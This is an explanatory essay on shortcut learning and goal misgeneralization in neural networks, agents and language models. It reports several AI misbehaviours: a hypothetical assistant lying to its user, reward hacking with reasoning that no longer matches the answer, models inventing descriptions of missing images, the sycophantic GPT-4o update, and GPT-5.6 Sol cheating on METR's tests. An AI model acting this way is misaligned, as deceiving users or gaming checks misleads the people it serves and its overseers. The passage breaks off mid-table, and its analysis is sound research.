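*Max-margin* solutions are usually desirable. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses the same theorem to explain why trained models do well on new data, since classifiers with large margins tend to generalise. That explanation applies to new data from the same source as the training data. In the small example, the max-margin solution classifies such data perfectly but is wrong after the flip.

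The result also depends on the training algorithm. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive methods such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, change which solution training favours. Coordinate descent changes one weight at a time and minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of the length of the weight vector. On the (y, 3y) data, it would produce the weights (0, 0.33), which give the real feature no influence.

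Mathematicians have extended the theorem to some deep networks. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning research methods, cites a proof by Lyu and Li for *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Lyu and Li also found that margins kept growing in small image networks after training error had reached zero. This supports the theory, but a large margin in a deep network doesn't reveal which visible features produced it, and we can't use the theorem to predict whether a skin classifier will use the ruler.

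Large language models fit the theorem even less well. It assumes that the model can eventually get every training example right, but the same opening words can continue in different ways, so no model can predict every next word correctly. Developers also commonly train these models with variants of Adam and stop long before any mathematical limit. As Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged in 2020, researchers can make strong claims about how training and architecture interact only in simple cases.

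### Defining a shortcut formally

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that fits the training data and passes a held-out test but fails on data that differ systematically. The intended rule works on those data too. This definition is easy to apply, but what counts as a shortcut depends on which other data the researchers choose. For example, a test on untreated patients would expose reliance on chest drains as a shortcut, but a test at another hospital might not.

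Li and colleagues describe two other ways to identify shortcuts. The first is to check whether a feature's link with the label is causal. If it isn't, the feature is a shortcut, so the drain would be one no matter how many hospitals used it. The second is to look for features that are brittle under deliberate changes to the input. The "non-distinguishing" levels from the first section, defined in 2025, apply the idea of a tie to an agent's goals.

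Li and colleagues' own 2026 definition compares two features within a model. They call a feature *core* if any two inputs share its value exactly when they share the correct label. To measure whether colour is a shortcut relative to the digit, they take pairs of images that differ in colour but not in digit group, and pairs that differ in digit group but not in colour. Each pair scores 1 if the model gives both images the same answer and 0 otherwise, and they subtract 1 from that score if the correct labels match. To get the *shortcut bias*, they subtract the colour pairs' average score from the digit pairs' average score and halve the result.

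A model that uses only colour averages −1 on the colour pairs and 1 on the digit pairs, giving a shortcut bias of 1. A model that uses only the digit scores 0 on both, giving a bias of 0. Researchers can calculate this bias without a causal theory, but they need to know both features in advance.

The paper also proves that a model has a shortcut whenever a core feature exists and the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The proof uses the model's own output as the shortcut feature, so the theorem also applies to a model whose mistakes are completely random. Because the theorem doesn't distinguish relying on the wrong cue from being inaccurate, it isn't evidence that shortcuts in the ordinary sense are everywhere.

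Li and colleagues model training as a game in which each training example is a player with two strategies. An example plays the core strategy if its effect on the weights mainly strengthens the part of the network that detects the core feature, and the shortcut strategy if it mainly strengthens the part that detects the shortcut. The payoff is the fall in that example's loss, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. In their model, every player ends up with the shortcut strategy when each update uses all the examples, and with the core strategy when each update uses a small random batch.

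The proof assumes that separate parts of the network already detect each feature, and that each example has one core feature and one shortcut. The experiment on coloured digits used a small network. The examples' gradients remained grouped by colour with full batches, but became grouped by digit with batches of 128. Held-out accuracy was 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with small ones. This gap is weak evidence about the shortcut, because colour still predicted the label in the held-out images.

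### Do networks always learn the easiest solution?

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution". The claim is hard to test if "easiest" means whatever the network learned. They partly address this by saying that ease depends on the architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimisation method. But researchers can use the claim to predict what a network will learn only if they can measure ease before training.

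The coloured digits give a mixed result if variation in the raw images is used as that measure. The network learned colour first, but the digit later became dominant. Colour alone could not fully solve the task because it was wrong in 10% of the images. Li and colleagues' full-batch and small-batch networks both reached 100% training accuracy but organised the examples differently. The data and the type of network were the same, so a definition of "easiest" would also have to account for batch size.

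Suhail and Sethi put a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels in each training image, in a position that always identified the class, and tested three kinds of network on images with and without it. Accuracy was nearly perfect with the patch and much lower without it, and longer training made the networks rely on the patch more. This fits the theory, because a perfect shortcut leaves no mistakes that training could correct by learning the real feature. Some of the drop in accuracy may have occurred because the networks were never trained on images without a patch.

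The drop in accuracy also depended on the architecture. It was largest for vision transformers, which compare all parts of an image with one another, and smallest for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that a convolutional network couldn't have used position to tell stars from moons. But Suhail and Sethi's convolutional networks still lost accuracy when the patch was gone, which suggests that convolution gives only partial protection.

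The two recent studies are harder to reconcile on how to train. Suhail and Sethi found more reliance on the shortcut with large learning rates, which make each update step bigger. Li and colleagues found less reliance with small batches, which they attribute to randomness in the updates. Bigger steps usually amplify that randomness, so one might expect them to reduce reliance too. The results could differ because the patch was a perfect predictor, unlike colour, but neither study varied both the learning rate and the reliability of the shortcut.

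Training does not always settle on the easier target alone. The COVID-19 networks responded to signs in the lungs as well as to markers, and the solution in the small example gives some weight to the real feature even though the shortcut would be enough. The evidence better supports the more limited claim that networks tend to learn highly available cues early and can keep relying on them when few training examples contradict them.

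## Experiments in which the right and wrong targets are known

When a hospital's neural network fails, researchers have to work out afterwards which cues its training images contained. Experimenters can avoid this by building the cues into the training data themselves. They usually make two targets agree throughout training, separate them in the test, and check which one the model follows. The coloured digits and white patches in the previous section are examples. Researchers can also leave the data unchanged and train the same model again.

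### The same training with a different random seed

A number called the random seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the network's starting weights. D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of models identically except for the seed and checked whether they failed in the same way.

One group of ten models looked for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. The models started from a network already trained on everyday photographs and differed only in their random weights at the start of the medical training. The researchers tested them on 3,712 images from familiar cameras and 287 from a type of camera absent from the training data. The models' AUCs varied more on the new camera. Smaller test sets produce more variation by chance, but a statistical test that allowed for this gave a p-value of 0.007, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

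Two of the eye models also differed in how well their predicted probabilities matched the actual rate of disease. The difference was clear on the new camera but barely noticeable on each of the four familiar ones.

The evidence from skin images is weaker. Researchers had ten models classify skin conditions from clinical photographs and compared the models' accuracy within each skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from the palest skin (I) to the darkest (VI). They then shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and measured the variation in accuracy again to see how much would arise by chance.

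| Skin type | Test images | p-value for the variation between models |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV stands out. Even if the seed made no difference, four independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

The effect is much clearer with everyday photographs. Fifty networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Starting from a larger network with more prior training raised accuracy but didn't remove the problem. Pairs of these larger networks disagreed on 9.4% of ordinary pictures and on 25.3% of pictures of the same kinds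 of object in unusual settings.

An experiment with BERT, an early language model, comes closer than these results to identifying what a particular network relied on. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT from scratch, then trained each copy 20 separate times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models did about equally well on the standard test, where their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgments. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. A model that ignored gender would rate the two pairs as equally similar.

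The models' gender associations correlated with the actual share of women in each profession, but the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the seeds. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the same correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Both causes from the last section seem to contribute. All the models used the gender cue to some extent, which suggests that the data encouraged it, but how heavily each one relied on it depended partly on chance.

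### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds is a standard planted-cue test in which a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Each image is a picture of a bird pasted onto a photograph of water or land. In the training images, most waterbirds have water behind them and most landbirds have land, so the network can use the background as a shortcut instead of the intended cue, the bird. The test set also includes the mismatched combinations.

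Researchers report both the average accuracy on such a test and the *worst-group accuracy*, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst. The numbers below are invented.

| Group | Share of images | Model that leans on the background | Model that looks at the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 71% | 99% | 93% |
| Waterbird on water | 24% | 98% | 92% |
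| Landbird on water | 4% | 65% | 91% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 40% | 90% |
| Average accuracy | | 96.8% | 92.7% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 40% | 90% |

A developer who chose by average accuracy would pick the model that relies on the background. Its average is high only because mismatched images are rare. If all four groups were equally common, it would average 75.5% and the other model 91.5%.

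Measuring worst-group accuracy requires someone to record the background of every test image, just as someone had to record which X-rays showed a chest drain. The smallest group may also contain too few images for a precise estimate. In a random sample of 1,000 images with these proportions, only ten would show a waterbird on land, so one extra mistake would change the worst-group figure by ten percentage points. A planted-cue test can avoid this small-sample problem by including as many mismatched images as the researchers need.

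### The agent that ran past the coin

Shah and colleagues count image shortcuts as a kind of goal misgeneralization. In their view, a skin classifier that relies on rulers has the goal of detecting rulers. But a classifier only outputs a label, so it's hard to tell whether it is doing the wrong task well or the right task badly. Langosco and colleagues argue that the two are easier to tell apart in agents, because researchers can observe both how well an agent moves around and where it goes.

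Their best-known agent, described in the first section, ran to the end of the level even when they had moved the coin. Its game, CoinRun, generates new levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. The agent also has to get past enemies and obstacles. The coin's usual place was next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. In the test, the researchers put it in random places that the agent could reach.

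How often the agent got the coin is a misleading measure of whether it was pursuing the coin, because an agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels, which got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. In a more direct test, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent's average reward barely changed.

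If the agent wasn't pursuing the coin, it could have been heading for the wall or moving right. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these two targets by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which supports "move right".

The agent also had a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps train the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall and fell after it passed through. A visible coin made no detectable difference. The two parts had therefore learned different proxies from the same correct reward, so inspecting the critic would have given the wrong answer about where the agent was going.

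### Breaking the tie

Varying the coin's position during training greatly reduced the problem. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, new agents were much more likely to go for it, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for an agent to find them anywhere in the test.

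Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that an agent heading for the corner still ends up close to any cheese placed near it, so those examples are only weak evidence against the shortcut.

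In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random position, so the agent could identify it by colour or shape but not by location. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted lines but success if they wanted yellow objects, and the training reward did not favour either goal.

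An agent can learn the wrong target even when it doesn't perfectly match the right one in training. Langosco and colleagues built a game in which an agent uses keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited how many chests the agent could open. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

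### Shields and needless questions

Shah and colleagues found a similar fault in a game where the agent collects apples and avoids monsters. The agent gains one point for each apple and loses one for each collision. A shield is worth no points, but it destroys the next monster that hits the agent. The researchers trained one agent on games of 25 steps and tested it on games of 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so collecting shields is sensible. In longer games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples.

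This agent had evidence of the right goal in training, because it sometimes got points for apples and never for shields. But it had seen few situations without monsters, and an agent that always preferred shields could still do well in a short game. An agent trained on games of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200. The agent learned the wrong goal because of the length of its training games, which a designer could easily have chosen for convenience.

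Their next example used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers instructed it to evaluate sums such as x + y − 3 and to give the answer once it had all the values. The prompt included ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns, in which the model asks for the value of each unknown before answering. Gopher handled new sums with one or three unknowns correctly. When a sum had no unknowns, it tended to ask a needless question first, such as what 6 was in 6 + 2.

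Shah and colleagues describe the goal Gopher learned as asking at least one question before answering. The only training was the text of a prompt, which didn't change the model's weights. Adding an example with no unknowns to the prompt would have removed the ambiguity, although the researchers don't report trying it.

### Failing competently

Langosco and colleagues give a formal test for whether a failing agent is still pursuing a goal. They calculate two probabilities for the path the agent followed. The first, p_agt, is the probability of that path if it came from an agent pursuing some reward, averaged over many possible rewards. The second, p_dev, is its probability if it came from a *device*, a rule for choosing actions that needn't aim at anything, averaged over many such rules. An agent's goal has misgeneralized if its reward in the new setting is low and p_agt is higher than p_dev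 on average.

Langosco and colleagues tested the method on a small grid where any square could be the goal. One policy went to the place where the goal had been in training, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. Another policy had memorised a single route and got lost when it started somewhere else. The method gave a probability of 0.07 that this one was an agent. A policy that found the goal wherever it was also scored 0.9999, so researchers need the reward as well to tell a right goal from a wrong one. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

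Shah and colleagues also require the model to be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They count a model as capable if a little extra training or a different prompt would make it do the task well. Without this condition, an agent that could no longer recognise coins might count as pursuing the wrong goal when it simply couldn't pursue the right one. They call their definition of capability provisional.

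Another of their games shows that greater skill can make the outcome worse. An agent earned points by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped any, so there were usually ten trees. As it learned to chop, its reward rose. Then it began to chop the last few trees too, which left most of its environments with none, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once all were gone, it wiped them out permanently.

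Up to the peak, getting better at chopping had always increased the agent's reward, so all its experience was consistent with both chopping as fast as possible and chopping sustainably. The early agent did no damage because it wasn't good enough at chopping for the difference to matter.

A more capable system might be better at working out what its designers meant and still not act on it. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that arranged Alice's dinners with friends before the pandemic and learned to book restaurants, when it should have learned to arrange meetings the way she prefers. When she asks for a video call during the pandemic, the assistant knows what she wants but talks her into a restaurant by telling her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID. A less capable assistant would have booked the table, and Alice would have cancelled it.

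The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that better capabilities could let AI systems pursue misaligned goals more effectively. This is a reason to expect more harm from a capable system that already has a wrong goal, but it doesn't show that capable systems are more likely to acquire one. Shah and colleagues list the effect of scale as an open question.

### Orbits without gravity

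A model can also reach the right answers by a method that is useless for anything else. Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, which also accounts for many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits had learned anything like Newton's law.

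They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It had 109 million parameters, and its task was to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

More accurate predictions of position couldn't have shown which method the network used, so Vafa and colleagues gave it a new task that should be easy for anyone who knows Newton's law. They trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet, then tested its predictions for the rest. For our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the others poorly.

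They then repeated the exercise with thousands of solar systems and used software to search for a formula that matched the network's predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The software found a different formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. As a control, Vafa and colleagues ran the same procedure on a simple model given the true masses, positions and velocities. The software recovered Newton's law all five times, so the test could be passed.

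The researchers also gave a smaller version of the test to three commercial language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model ten force values from each of five solar systems, without saying that the values were forces, and most of the predictions were poor. This is weak evidence about language models, because there were so few examples and the researchers didn't train the models on the task.

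A parallel experiment with the board game Othello gives a better idea of what networks learn than the orbit test, which doesn't identify what the network had learned in place of Newton's law. Networks trained on lists of Othello moves almost always predicted legal ones. When Vafa and colleagues trained one further to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the board it drew frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks also tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Training had only required legal moves, and the networks seem to have retained roughly as much information about the board as they needed to predict them.

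### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that design choices explain much of the orbit network's failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate the distances needed to calculate forces.

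They trained new networks on plain coordinates, adding some noise so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions each network could see. With equal time steps of length Δt, and in units where the sun's pull at distance 1 equals 1, Newton's law gives approximately

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position − Δt² × (current position)/r³.

Two positions are therefore enough if the network can work out the last term, which comes from gravity. A network that sees a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it.

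To find out which method each network used, the researchers checked how well a linear formula could predict the force, or the dimensions of the ellipse, from the network's internal activity.

| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The networks that were given few positions had become more Newtonian, and those given many more Keplerian. The Keplerian networks predicted better because averaging over many positions reduces the effect of noise. A developer choosing by accuracy would therefore have rejected the Newtonian ones.

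The result is good evidence that design can change what a network learns, but it doesn't overturn the earlier finding. Liu and colleagues used a simpler problem in which every sun pulls equally hard, so the force depends only on the planet's position, whereas the masses varied in the 2025 data. They also measured what information was present inside the network, which is different from what Vafa and colleagues tested, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use on a new task. Fitting ellipses was the better method for predicting orbits, which is the task both teams set, and it is a mistake only if the goal was for the network to learn physics.

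### How far built-in ambiguity can take the evidence

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) applied the same design to a language model, rewarding it for correct answers in a training set where the correct answer was also the one in position A. The model learned to favor position A. This preference extended to kinds of questions absent from its training, and its written reasoning no longer matched the answer it chose. Every training example was factually and logically correct, so checking them for errors would have found none.

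*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general proof that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals, much like the "non-distinguishing" levels in the first section, may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal elsewhere. The proof doesn't establish how likely this is. Such ambiguity also isn't necessary in practice, since the agents that hoarded keys and shields learned the wrong goal even though their rewards distinguished it from the right one.

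Most of these experiments can't measure how often this happens. The experimenters put the coin at the end of every level and then moved it, so the result doesn't show how many ordinary training sets contain such a tie between targets. Shah and colleagues say that many of their examples were designed to display the fault and give little information about how often it occurs. D'Amour and colleagues' retraining experiments are closer to ordinary practice, because they used models built for real applications and planted no cue, but the researchers still chose the stress tests.

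Any training environment has many features that never vary, such as the position of the coin or the absence of a pandemic. Shah and colleagues suggest changing these features in the test to estimate what fraction of the changes make a system pursue the wrong goal.

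## Language models and agents that score well without doing the task

Tests for language models can also contain accidental patterns, and researchers have found some by hiding part of each question. In one standard test, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The second sentence alone shouldn't be enough to decide. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues each studied models that saw only the second sentence. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits this work with exposing patterns left by how people wrote the data.

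Suppose that people asked to write a sentence that contradicts another usually put "not" or "nobody" in it. A model can then answer "contradiction" whenever it finds one of those words. Even a model that is given both sentences can use this shortcut, and its score won't show that it did.

### Medical questions without the picture

Developers often test multimodal models, which take images as well as text, on multiple-choice medical questions that pair a picture with a short description of the patient. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the pictures from two sets of these questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 questions from *JAMA*.

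A doctor can sometimes name a disease from the patient's history alone, so a good score without the picture isn't necessarily a fault. But it makes the 86.6% poor evidence that GPT-5 can read medical images. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. Guessing would get 20% of these right.

| Model | With the picture | Without it |
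|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% |

GPT-4o did worse than chance because it usually refused to choose. Refusing would be the right response in a hospital if the scan were missing, but the test counts it as a wrong answer.

The researchers then replaced wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. With all four replaced, GPT-5's accuracy without pictures fell to exactly 20%, although the right answer was still on the list. GPT-5 had apparently been using the original set of options. When the question is just "What is the diagnosis?", the options may be the only way to identify the published case it comes from, so a model trained on that case could use them to recall the answer. The options might also reveal the answer by themselves, for example if the wrong ones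 are all variations on the right one. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

These models did use the pictures, since their accuracy was much higher with them. In another test, Gu and colleagues swapped the pictures in 40 questions for ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which the researchers interpret as brittle reliance on learned pairings of image and answer. But a model that ignored the new pictures and kept its old answers would have scored close to zero, so GPT-5 was often following the pictures. The researchers also acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder to read.

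### How much of a score survives

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the pictures or video from six widely used benchmarks, three of them medical. Four leading models of 2025 kept an average of 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. They often described the missing picture in detail, and nothing in those descriptions distinguished them from descriptions of pictures the models had actually been shown.

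That average makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because it includes correct guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. If a model scores 70% with the images, random guessing would score about 50%, which is 71% of the model's accuracy.

Asadi and colleagues got a more convincing result with a small language model that can't process images. They trained it on the text of ReXVQA, a set of nearly 700,000 questions about chest X-rays, and tested it on questions that the benchmark's makers had kept private. It outscored all the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described what the X-rays supposedly showed. The private questions came from the same source as the training questions, so keeping them secret prevented memorisation but didn't remove the patterns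 in the wording.

Benchmark designers commonly check for such patterns by telling a model that the picture is missing, asking for its best guess, and discarding the questions it gets right. GPT-5.1 scored lower under these instructions than when Asadi and colleagues left out the picture without mentioning it, so the usual check can miss questions that need no picture. They infer that a model answers more conservatively and makes less use of hidden patterns when told to guess, but they didn't examine the model's internals to confirm this.

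Wang and colleagues tried to identify particular cues. Across six medical benchmarks, a group of openly available models averaged 62.6% accuracy with the full question, 54.0% without the picture and 29.7% with only the answer options. One suspected cue was length, because question writers sometimes make the right answer the longest and most specific. The researchers edited the options in 306 questions with this flaw to remove the difference, keeping the picture, the question and the correct answer the same. Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points.

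Editing might have made the questions harder, so the researchers checked which wrong answers the models had switched to. The models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited ones 2.9 points less often. This fits a preference for longer answers much better than general confusion. The effect is modest even in questions selected for the flaw, so length can explain only a small part of the models' performance without pictures.

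*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes a way to separate patterns in a benchmark from general knowledge. Designers train a text-only model on part of the test and see how much it improves on the rest. This training raised a model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, whose questions are built from templates. It helped little on MMMU, whose questions demand a lot of academic knowledge, even though GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. GPT-4o was therefore probably relying on knowledge, or on memory of the questions, more than on patterns in the test.

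Designers can also delete the questions that models answer correctly without pictures, but this makes the score too low. When Asadi and colleagues did this to MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, 240 of its 1,042 questions remained and GPT-5.1's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The deletions removed questions that models had guessed correctly by chance as well as faulty ones, and probably left a surplus of questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using such scores only to compare the models whose answers determined which questions were deleted.

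Designing a benchmark to resist shortcuts from the start is also hard. *NeuroQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about brain scans, balances its answers to remove easy patterns. Answering from the text alone still scores 49.4%, compared with 39.5% by chance. Clinicians averaged 48.9% on a sample of 100 questions.

### Robots that follow the scenery

Testing a model without images can show that it doesn't need them, but not whether it ignores them when they are present. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, October 2026) addresses a similar question by putting two inputs in conflict. It studies vision-language-action models, which control a robot using camera images and an instruction in words.

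In one experiment, a physical robot had to put a cup on a target to its left or right, as instructed. In training, every "left" demonstration had a purple cup and a blue towel in the background, while every "right" demonstration had a green cup and no towel. The robot could therefore learn where to put the cup without using the instruction. The test included both the familiar pairings and the crossed ones.

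| Instruction | Purple cup, towel | Green cup, no towel |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Same as training | Crossed |
| Right | Crossed | Same as training |

In a crossed trial, the instruction calls for one task and the visual cue goes with another. Gerigk and colleagues define the *shortcut rate* as the percentage of all crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task that goes with the visual cue. A trial can't count as both a success and a shortcut, and it counts as neither if the robot fails without attempting that task.

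Two simulations used the same design, with the camera angle or the background colour as the cue. π0 and SmolVLA are existing robot models. SmolVLA-V1 is a version of SmolVLA with an older component for processing images and language.

| Setting | Cue | Model | Success, familiar pairings | Success, crossed | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Camera angle | π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
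| Simulation | Camera angle | SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| Simulation | Background | π0 | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Simulation | Background | SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| Physical robot | Cup colour | SmolVLA-V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Physical robot | Cup colour and towel | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

SmolVLA-V1 carried out every instruction correctly in the familiar scenes with the towel, but it went to the wrong target every time in the crossed scenes, much as the CoinRun agent ran past the coin. The physical results come from one trained model per condition and 40 crossed trials per model, which is enough to establish a difference this large.

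The rows for SmolVLA show why the shortcut rate is useful. SmolVLA's success rate on the crossed trials was almost as low as π0's, but it never went for the target that matched the cue, so it may have been attempting the right task and failing.

The models in each simulation had the same demonstrations, so the data can't fully explain which of them learned the shortcut. General ability didn't predict it either. Gerigk and colleagues built one variant with the vision-language component that had the best average benchmark scores, and its shortcut rate was high. They also blocked the flow of information inside several models and found that the visual cue pushed the planned action towards the shortcut in the early layers. In the more robust models, later layers used the instruction to push the action back.

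As a remedy, the researchers added a classifier during training that tried to identify the task from the image features, and they trained the image-processing part of the model to make the classifier fail. This made the image a less stable guide to the task, so the instruction became more convenient to use. SmolVLA-V1 then succeeded in all the crossed trials with the cup and towel. In the camera-angle simulation, π0's shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0%, though its success rate rose only to 48%. Another model, π0.5, kept a shortcut rate of about 90% in one of three training runs. The method also requires task labels, and the researchers tested it only with pairs of tasks.

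### Rewards for approval

Developers train chatbots partly on people's reactions. They want helpful answers but can't measure helpfulness directly, so they may reward answers that users like. Approval is then a proxy label, as cost was in the hospital software.

Training a chatbot on users' thumbs-up ratings can favour flattery. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about their business plans, 70 of which are sound. An honest chatbot praises the sound plans and criticises the other 30, while a flattering one praises all 100. If 90% of users who receive praise give a thumbs-up, and 50% of those who receive criticism do, the honest chatbot gets 78 thumbs-up and the flattering one gets 90. Training on these ratings would favour the flattering chatbot, even though it gives 30 people bad advice.

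In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because of a fault of this kind. The company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The update was *sycophantic*: it tended to please users at the expense of helping them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

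The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that it believes this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the new reward, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

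Before the release, OpenAI found that its offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, "generally looked good", especially those that tested behaviour. The small number of users who tried the update in an *A/B test*, which compares two versions on real users, also seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

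That A/B test was a weak check for this fault because it relied on ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, which favored much the same behavior as the new training signal. A model that had learned to win approval would probably pass.

People noticed the fault by talking to the model. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because of the good results. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported widespread complaints after the release that ChatGPT was flattering people and even supporting delusions. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

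People can enjoy one flattering answer and still object to a flattering assistant, so the complaints need not contradict the A/B test. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and give its testers' impressions more weight. Both changes should help with sycophancy. The testers' impressions may prove more valuable, because a sycophancy test does little to catch faults that nobody has identified yet.

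### Coding agents and their tests

When a developer rewards an agent for writing code that passes automatic tests, passing the tests is a proxy for writing a working program. This reward seems better than approval because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but tests cover only some of what the program should do. An agent with wide access to a computer may also be able to influence the test results without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking.

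METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to measure its *50% time horizon*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains this as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. On METR's usual test set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model so far. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows.

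The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
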